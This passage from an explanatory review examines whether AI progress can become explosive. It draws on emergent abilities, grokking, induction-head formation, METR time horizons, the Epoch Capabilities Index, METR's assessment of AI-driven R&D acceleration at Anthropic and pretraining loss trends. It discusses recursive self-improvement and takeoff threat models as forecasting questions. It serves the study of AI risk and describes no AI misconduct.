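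Model collapse is therefore a danger for a loop that trains a model on its own output without checking it. It is only weak evidence that a loop will fail if it filters the output or keeps the old data, as AI companies do when they train on synthetic text.

### Zenil's argument about outside signal

Zenil uses these ideas to argue that the singularity is not near without something more than self-training. His strongest point concerns the training objective. Suppose a new model *R* learns to predict the outputs of an old model *Q*, with the same kind of penalty as in pretraining. Its average penalty is

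(the unpredictability of *Q*'s outputs) + (the mismatch between *Q* and *R*).

Training can reduce only the mismatch, which reaches zero when *R* is identical to *Q*. A model that learns to imitate itself perfectly therefore stays the same. Any improvement must come from something that changes the target, such as a filter, a reward or new data.

The revised version of the paper shows that a model does not have to degenerate if the share of outside signal in its training shrinks towards zero, correcting an earlier version's stronger claim that it must. If each new model learns perfectly from a mixture of real data and its predecessor's output, and the real share is α, its distance from the truth is (1 − α) times its predecessor's. Whether this distance disappears depends on how much correction accumulates over all the rounds. With real shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the distance after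 *t* rounds is 1/(*t* + 1) of the original, so it shrinks to zero even though the real share does too. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half the original distance always remains.

Outside signal in Zenil's sense doesn't have to come from people. It can come from the rules of a game, a proof checker or a failed experiment. His mathematics therefore rules out improvement by pure imitation, but none of the successful methods above relies on that. Chen and colleagues observe a similar pattern in the experimental literature, where self-improvement is strongest with formal verifiers and weakest when a model relies only on its own assessment.

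Zenil also argues that no amount of processing can add information about the world beyond what the data and background knowledge already contain. But processing can make more of that information usable. Suppose a ball is hidden in one of 1,024 closed boxes. Together, the boxes contain 10 bits of information about where it is, but someone with time to open only half of them learns 5.5 bits on average. More computing power is like opening more boxes. It helps a great deal in mathematics, where the axioms already determine which proofs are valid, but it can't replace the experiments that Kelly had in mind.

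Zenil's remedy is to search for short programs that could have generated the observations, giving more weight to shorter ones. Many different mechanisms can produce the same data, so a model may predict well without having found the right one. In one of his tests, a statistical method predicted the next bit of a sequence much better than a Transformer but was no better at recovering the rule behind it. This is a good reason not to judge a model by its predictions alone, but it doesn't show that progress requires the kind of symbolic programs he favours. Zenil accepts that a neural network could learn to do this kind of search.

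His argument about judges is more persuasive. A proof checker never needs to improve, because the standard for a valid proof stays the same. But a system meant to get better at everything will also have to improve its own tests, which brings back the problem of how it could tell whether the new tests are better.

Zhang and colleagues find no deployed system that convincingly achieves recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, where the system also gets better at improving itself. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, warn that a series of better models doesn't establish that the process producing them has improved. Absolute Zero, R-Zero and G-Zero updated the model's weights each round but kept the training algorithm and the rules for choosing what to learn from that people had written.

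## Do abilities appear suddenly as a model is trained or enlarged?

Gains from self-training usually shrink from one round to the next. A sudden jump in ability within a single training run would avoid that problem. Researchers have seen sudden gains when comparing models of different sizes and when following one network through its training. Whether these gains could start an explosion depends on how large and broad they are, and on whether learning speeds up afterwards.

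### Abilities that only larger models have

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and they collected dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute. The 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better, after about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute before their scores also rose.

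Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and without the changes they had suggested. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models would have expected PaLM to fail.

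These comparisons are between finished models, so they don't show what happened during any one training run. The size at which an ability appears can also vary. In one set of experiments, training on written instructions helped only models with about 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from much smaller models of a different design.

### How scoring can create a jump

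In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is *L* tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is

*p*^*L*.

With ten tokens, steady improvement on each token gives the following results.

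| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

For the same models, the number of wrong tokens falls gradually, while the number of perfect answers stays near zero at first and then rises rapidly. A small test exaggerates this jump because it can miss rare successes. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will score zero on a test of 100 questions about 90% of the time.

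Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored answers by how many digits needed correcting, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest models beat chance. They also looked at the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full credit if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and none otherwise. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

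Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that scoring by exact match can make gradual gains look sudden, and on six of their tasks they found that small models were already assigning higher probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they could not predict from this at what size the scores would start to rise.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

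The mirage argument explains much of the early evidence, but not all of it. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same text and compared them by pretraining loss, their average error in predicting the next token. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, two of exam questions and two of math word problems, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats (roughly 3.2 bits) per token, and then began to improve. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

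For the examination questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which avoids all-or-nothing scoring. This probability also stayed flat and then rose, so the threshold seems to be real, at least on these tests. Once the models had passed it, their scores climbed gradually rather than jumping to mastery.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a Transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Changing the metric will not remove this threshold, but the result concerns one carefully chosen problem.

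Chance also plays a part, because training starts from random weights and a different start, or "seed", can give a different result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The groups remained distinct when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

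As the networks grew, the share of random seeds that succeeded rose gradually. Suppose it rises from 40% at one size to 60% at the next. A researcher who trains one network of each size then has a 36% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, which looks like a breakthrough even though only the odds changed. Both sides are therefore partly right, since each network either learns the skill or doesn't, but the chance of learning it changes smoothly. Below a minimum size, however, no seed worked.

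The point at which a skill becomes useful can also matter more than how smoothly it improves. A bank transfer fails even if nine of the ten digits in the account number are right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the choice of metric partly depends on what counts as mastering a task. For some tasks, exact match is the right metric and the sudden rise in usefulness is real. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, which seems fair, though the two sides are often measuring different things.

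### Grokking and what builds up beneath it

A sudden gain within a single training run is closer to what the hypothesis requires. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported a striking example in *Grokking*. They trained a Transformer with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, which is like arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. The network saw half of all possible equations, with each number replaced by an arbitrary symbol, and had to work out the rest.

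Within 1,000 training steps, the network correctly answered nearly all the equations it had seen but did no better than chance on the others, as one would expect if it had memorised its data. It showed almost no sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps. Its accuracy on the unseen equations then rose, becoming nearly perfect close to a million steps into training. Nobody changed the data or corrected anything in between. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

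The rise took several times as many steps as the wait before it, though it looks abrupt on a graph with a logarithmic time axis. Grokking also depends on the amount of data. In a similar task, when the network was trained on 25–30% of the possible equations, removing one percentage point made the wait 40–50% longer. With plenty of data, the network improved on seen and unseen equations at about the same time.

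Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took such a network apart to see what it had been doing during the wait. Theirs had learned addition modulo 113, so that 60 + 70 = 17. It had found a method that its designers did not put in. It turned each number into a position on a circle, combined the two rotations, and gave every possible answer *c* a score that added up terms of the form

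cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

for five different values of *k*. Each term is largest when *c* is the right answer. A single term would be risky, because the wave with *k* = 14 reaches 0.998 at an answer that is wrong by 8. The other waves are not high at the same wrong answers, so the total has a clear peak at the right one.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's method, they measured how much of it was already present in the saved versions of the network. They removed either everything except the five waves from the output, or only the waves, and checked how the predictions changed. They found three phases, counted here in passes through the training data.

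| Passes | What happened inside | What the test scores showed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | The network memorised the training equations | No generalisation |
| 1,400–9,400 | The circular method gradually formed | Still almost nothing |
| 9,400–14,000 | The network dropped its memorised answers | A sudden rise |

Training penalises large weights. The circular method solves the whole problem with smaller weights than memorisation requires, so the penalty pushes the network towards it. This method had been forming for thousands of passes by the time the test score rose. Nanda and colleagues could see this gradual change only because they had first worked out the method in a finished network, and they had no general way to predict when a jump would come.

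It is also unclear how much grokking matters for large models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that in typical large-scale training, performance on new data closely follows performance on the training data. Language models usually train on most of their text only about once, as *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) notes, so they have little chance to memorise it over thousands of passes.

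Something similar can still happen on a smaller scale. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tracked how models learned to prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. In all five areas of grammar they studied, the models generalised only some time after seeing the relevant phrases. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), different abilities go through grokking at different times in pretraining, which makes a simultaneous leap in all of them less likely.

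### Induction heads

The clearest sudden change in ordinary language-model training comes early. It involves a Transformer's attention heads, each of which draws information from selected earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines a pair of heads that together continue a repeated pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the pair raises the predicted probability of B. The first head records, at each token, which token came before it. The second, called the induction head, uses these records to find what followed A last time.

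This rule is very simple, but it works for any A and B, including combinations the model never saw in training. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model that has this rule gets better at finishing the name "Dursley" after the first few mentions. It also gets worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model learns from the text in front of it by comparing its penalty on the 50th token with its penalty on the 500th. Before the change, the difference was under 0.15 natural-log units, meaning the model gave the correct token at most about 1.16 times as much probability late in the text as early on. After the change, the difference was about 0.4, or about 1.5 times as much probability. The whole change happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, about 1–2% of a large run.

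Evidence besides the timing suggests that induction heads caused the improvement in small models. Models with a single layer, which cannot form these heads in the usual way, never improved much. When the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer could form them, those models improved too. Removing the heads from small models took away most of the ability. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the heads and the improvement appeared together, so other mechanisms may contribute.

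### Can anyone see a jump coming?

The formation of induction heads turns out to be quite predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size *B* (how many stretches of text the model sees before each adjustment of its weights) and the length *C* of each stretch in tokens. The heads formed after about

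570,000 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

tokens. Doubling the batch size therefore means that the model reads about 55% more text before the change, but needs about 23% fewer adjustments. The predictions correlated almost perfectly with the observed times (*r* = 0.986), and model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. An abrupt change can be as regular as water boiling, once somebody has worked out what it depends on.

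More specific skills appear less predictably. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined public models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, and the others learned it at widely different times. All models with at least 160 million parameters learned it, and larger models generally learned it earlier. When a model learned a skill, its probability of giving the right answer rose sharply between two saved versions.

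The jumps usually came from the model learning to attend to the right earlier tokens. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after a jump into the version from just before it, and this recovered most of the improvement. The earlier version could therefore already do most of what the task required.

That suggests watching for the parts of a skill before the skill itself appears. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) did this with 30 small Transformers that differed only in their seeds. They acquired induction after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. An alarm based on the first head of the pair went off a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, about 15% of the training, and almost perfectly predicted the order in which the runs would acquire it. The overall training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only about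 50 steps' notice.

Howe then tried to make the alarm fail. In ten runs on text without repetition, where induction could not develop, it did not go off. But in an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, it went off in all ten runs in which induction was impossible. Combining the alarm with an early sign in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms. The amount of warning also changed by a factor of about 2.3 when Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, although the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the jump.

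These results are good, but they concern an ability whose parts researchers already understand, in models thousands of times smaller than commercial ones. Nobody has a comparable list of the parts that make up the ability to design an experiment or find a new learning algorithm. A developer might therefore get early warning only of familiar abilities.

### Sudden gains in reinforcement learning

Abilities can also appear suddenly when a model learns by trial and reward. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter model puzzles about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write its solutions in a programming language the researchers had invented, so it could not have seen them in pretraining. It failed every puzzle, even with 128 attempts at each.

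Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the model never solved a puzzle and so had no successes to learn from. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This helped for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct. They then went back to rewarding only complete solutions, and little seemed to happen for about 450 more steps. Then the model found the strategy and solved nearly every puzzle in the family. It had made about 350,000 attempts during the apparent lull, at 768 per step.

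This is stronger evidence of a new ability than the small gains behind the earlier dispute over whether reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model can already do. But it depended on engineered knowledge, because people designed the puzzles, the tests and the change of reward halfway through. The same recipe failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit never led to a complete solution. Practice on other kinds of puzzle helped only when they also involved matching patterns of colours. Puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers did not help.

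In a second experiment, the model learned to write simulations of bouncing balls. Its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% after around 200 steps, but the new skill also had limits. Sun and colleagues found that the model could often combine features it had practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity, and it succeeded 60–70% of the time on some combinations. It succeeded less than 10% of the time on the hardest versions, and almost never on unusual cases that called for a different kind of solution, such as a ball that repeats its path exactly.

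Steady learning can look sudden because each success makes further successes more likely. Suppose the odds of success grow a hundredfold every 200 steps. A model that starts with a success rate of 0.01% reaches about 1% after 200 steps, 50% after 400 and 99% after 600. The odds grow at the same rate throughout, but a graph of the success rate looks almost flat for the first 200 steps and then rises sharply over the next 400.

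*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyzes a model that trains on easy and hard problems together. It proves that if one level of difficulty is much harder than the last, the model gets almost no reward on it for a long time and then masters it quickly. Whether an ability appears suddenly therefore depends partly on the gaps in difficulty between tasks, which people usually choose at present.

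### How large are the known jumps?

A model can go from almost complete failure to near-perfect performance on a single task, as the coloured-tape puzzles show. An intelligence explosion would need a jump across many skills at once, for which the evidence is much weaker. Suppose a model learns 10,000 separate skills, each abruptly and at a random point in training. It will learn about 100 of them, give or take 10, during any 1% of training, so its overall progress will look steady. A broad jump would require many skills to depend on the same missing piece.

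Induction heads are probably the best example of such a piece. Most individual skills have too little effect to show up in the average penalty over all text, but the formation of induction heads makes a visible bump in it. The broad rise on the examination tests is harder to interpret. One of these tests covers 57 subjects, but Zhao and colleagues found that success on it depends partly on learning to answer in multiple-choice format. In some of their runs, small models differed mainly in whether they had learned to produce a valid choice. A model that learns this format could appear to improve in dozens of subjects at once. The format can't be the whole explanation, though, because the mathematical word problems in Du and colleagues' experiments were not multiple-choice and started to improve at about the same loss.

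AlphaZero, a game-playing network, also learned several things close together. Nanda and colleagues cite a study which found that it picked up many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and rediscovered much of human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000. This progress was broad for chess, but it was limited to that one game.

None of these jumps changed the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights. Induction heads come closest to making the learner itself learn faster, because they make a model better at learning from the text in front of it. If they had also made it better at learning from its training data, and this had led to further improvements of the same kind, it would have looked like the start of a runaway process. Instead, the loss fell faster while the heads formed and then more slowly again. The score for learning from context, which compares predictions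 at two points in the text, stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training in both large and small models. Olsson and colleagues caution that the mechanism may have kept developing, since predictions at both points were improving.

A jump within one training run could still matter a lot if it produced a model good enough to do AI research. As with the 50-step proof described earlier, making fewer errors on each step could turn almost certain failure on a long research project into frequent success. A company would have very little warning of this if it counted only finished projects, but it could see the error rate falling if it tracked individual steps.

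## Has AI progress over the years come in jumps, and is it speeding up?

The sudden gains that researchers have found inside training runs were narrow. A broad gain would be visible from outside, as a model far better than all earlier ones. Researchers have tracked AI systems for decades, so we can look for such jumps in the record and for signs that progress is speeding up, though the results depend partly on how we graph the data.

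### One record, three curves

Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose strength has grown roughly in a straight line in Elo points but exponentially in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. These describe the same growth, because a lead of *d* Elo points means odds of 10^(*d*/400) to 1. Suppose a program starts 400 points behind a champion and gains 50 points a year.

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Expected score |
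|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 0.1 to 1 | 9% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 24 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Progress looks steady in the Elo column but explosive in the odds, while the expected score rises quickly in the middle and then stalls. None of these scales gives the true curve, so "AI progress is accelerating" has no definite meaning without a specified scale.

A kink, or sudden change in the rate of progress, still shows up after a smooth change of scale. If the program gained 50 points a year up to some date and 100 a year afterwards, the odds and the expected score would also start rising twice as fast on that date, because any smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after it by the same factor. Kinks are therefore the most useful thing to look for in the data on AI, since they are harder to explain away than a gradual bend, which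 can be an artefact of the scale.

### How often has technology jumped?

In 2020, the research group AI Impacts published the results of a search for sudden advances in the history of technology. For each of 37 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure or the speed of the fastest message across the Atlantic, the researchers extrapolated past progress to estimate how many years' worth each new record represented. They found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps.

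AI Impacts estimates that the first nuclear weapons, the most famous of the ten, increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of progress. But four of the ten concern crossing the Atlantic: two telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight in 1919 and the first intercontinental missile. Aeroplanes had been gaining range for years before that flight, but this didn't shorten a passenger's crossing time until one could fly the whole way. A jump in a result can therefore come from a gradual improvement that crosses a threshold.

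The search probably overstates how common jumps are, since many trends were included because someone had suggested they contained one. Chess programs improved much more smoothly. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' progress in their Elo ratings between 1984 and 2018, and the most notable jump was about four years' progress. So large jumps happen, but they are rare enough that anyone predicting one for AI needs a specific reason.

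### Does a mediocre self-improver come first?

Recursive self-improvement could be a reason to expect a sudden jump. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued against this in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving AI, he wrote, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it. A slightly worse version is usually possible a little earlier and is still worth a lot of money, so companies will build it and use it. Progress will therefore already be faster by the time the great one arrives, and it will have less of a lead.

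Christiano called this a slow takeoff, though it would still be fast. He predicted that the world economy would double within four years before it first doubled within one, and he expected people to see the change coming. He allowed for exceptions, such as the discovery of a single missing insight that greatly improved AI.

Yudkowsky debated the essay with him in 2021. He accepted that weaker systems would come first, but doubted that they would matter much or for long. He also thought regulation and other frictions could keep AI from showing up in economic growth until very late. An example he had used since 2008 shows how smooth inputs can have an abrupt result. In the first nuclear reactor, each neutron led on average to *k* new ones, and Enrico Fermi's team raised *k* by adding layers of uranium and graphite. While *k* is below 1, one neutron leads to a total of

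1 / (1 − *k*)

neutrons, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Above 1, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it.

The reactor is a good argument for thresholds, but it also supports Christiano's view. Fermi measured the pile's growing response as layers were added and predicted which layer would start the chain reaction. The mediocre reactors came first, and anyone who knew what to measure had plenty of warning. Whether we get similar warning with AI depends partly on how good the available measurements are.

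### Measuring AI by the length of a task

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, developed one of the best-known measures of AI progress. Its staff time skilled people on a large collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then let an AI system try them. They fit a curve to show how the system's chance of success changes as the human time grows. The system's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the METR researchers behind the measure, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means the model has an even chance of succeeding at a task that would take a skilled person that long, not that the model itself works for that long.

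METR's first paper on the subject, from 2025, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of a later model, puts the doubling time since 2024 at roughly three months. This is a kink in the trend, from growth of about 3.3 times a year to about 16 times a year, though it coincided with a new way of training models to reason at length.

The time horizon can also grow faster and faster while the system improves at a steady rate. Suppose a system makes a fatal mistake in 4% of the hours it works, and engineers remove one percentage point every year. Its horizon then goes from 17 hours to 23, 34 and 69, and becomes infinite in the fourth year, when no mistakes are left. The measure is also less reliable for the best systems, because few tasks in the collection are long enough to make them fail. METR titled its November 2026 capability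 update with a warning that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI gets around the limits of any one test by merging many of them. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and chooses the values so that a model's expected score on a benchmark is as close as possible to

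1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

This is a form of the Elo formula, with tests in place of opponents. Even a straight line on the index therefore means that the odds of getting a question right grow exponentially.

The best score began rising roughly twice as fast in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, and from September 2024 it rose by about 14 points a year. The table starts from OpenAI's o3 and compares a line rising at that rate with some of the records Epoch AI lists, plus the one from November 2026.

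| Model | Date | Score | 14 points a year from o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 | 155 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 159 | 159 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 169 |

The November record is about five points, or four months, ahead of the trend line. A single score is often uncertain by two or three points either way, so the lead is noticeable but short. GPT-6 Astra held the previous record, 169, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new one about a week later.

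Epoch AI found an acceleration in 2024 on several measures but none on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. The lack of acceleration may be because companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work. If so, part of the acceleration on other measures came from training on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain.

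### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public scores arrive late and leave out models that companies keep private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to examine what those scores miss. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the data analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

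METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes mostly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes scores for unreleased models. Since October 2025, these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only statistical noise. METR also varied its analysis, for example by changing which models it counted, and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

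METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If that figure is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR was confident that training compute had not caused the change, because compute had grown no faster than before. It thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

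Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

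Anthropic had been more cautious in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the company's August risk report, in which it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

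METR's assessment is good evidence for Christiano's view. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of training a model. So there is now an AI that is still mediocre at improving AI, people are paying a great deal to use it, and its effect is measurable.

### A step at Mythos, or a steeper slope?

Much of the argument about these numbers concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and which scored far above the company's earlier trend. Anthropic's estimates of the pace of progress at that point ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times the earlier rate. The analysis *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates that the highest estimate would mean 8.6 months of ordinary progress in about two months.

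Mythos belonged to a new family of models above Opus, which had been Anthropic's largest. A company can get a better model by building a bigger one, and doing so once need not change the pace of progress afterward. A year at the old rate with one such step would yield about 18.6 months of progress, while a year at 1.9 times the old rate would yield about 22.8 months. With only a handful of models, it is easy to mistake one pattern for the other.

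Later models help distinguish a single jump from a lasting acceleration, because after a single jump progress should return to the old slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump, but argues that the internal models rule it out because they continued to climb steeply. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's central estimate.

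Another objection is that AI coding assistants may not have caused the recent speed-up. The blogger nostalgebraist, responding to METR in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that the industry's pace doubled in 2024 because OpenAI's did, and OpenAI's models dominated the index at the time. Anthropic's own trend did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company seems to have sped up once, at different times. Nobody credited coding assistants with the first change, since they were not good enough yet, so the second may be the same advance in reasoning training reaching Anthropic a year later.

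This is a serious alternative, and it fits METR's own view that other causes mattered in late 2025. METR replies that AI is now the main reason the faster pace has continued, but the evidence for that is redacted. The objection is also limited, because the two companies' trends could have the same shape but different causes, and a one-off improvement in training would not explain why Anthropic's staff report getting so much more work done.

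An industry's total growth can also speed up even if no single company's does. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company has revenue of 10 that triples every year, and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold, their combined revenue goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270. Its annual growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold and then 6.7-fold, although each company grows at a constant rate. Progress measured by whichever company is ahead can speed up in the same way when a faster company takes the lead.

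### A sharp break in the loss curve

Pretraining loss, the average penalty for predicting text badly, avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of exam questions, and a model can't improve its score by writing out a longer chain of reasoning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that loss is the key to understanding AI progress, because almost everything else developers do makes use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict. He published OpenAI's measurements so that companies could begin to use loss as a shared safety standard.

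The measurements cover 13 models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. These small differences are on a logarithmic scale. If it uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, a drop from 0.91 to 0.76 means the model gives each correct token about 16% more probability on average. Over a passage of 100 tokens, that makes the correct text about three million times more probable.

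In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. By this fit, it fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, compared with about 0.07 in the three years before it. A paper from December 2025 had found no break in the loss curve, which was a fair reading at the time, but the break came about two months later.

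Standard scaling laws would instead have predicted a slowdown. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the loss that training can still remove. If the fraction is 10%, that part of the loss goes from 1.00 to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73, so each drop is smaller than the last. For the loss to start falling faster, either compute must grow much faster or methods must improve.

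Much of the sevenfold acceleration may also have a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI fell behind and then caught up. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problems, and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, in much the same terms. The numbers make this plausible. GPT-4 alone improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, more than the fitted line falls in the next three years, which suggests that there was little progress for a long time after GPT-4. A single line from GPT-4 in early 2023 to the 0.76 that OpenAI reached in 2026 falls by only 0.04 to 0.05 a year.

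Gw offers this as the hypothesis that rival explanations must improve on, but nobody outside OpenAI can test it properly yet. Data from a company that kept up its pretraining would help, and Anthropic has begun to release some. In December, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

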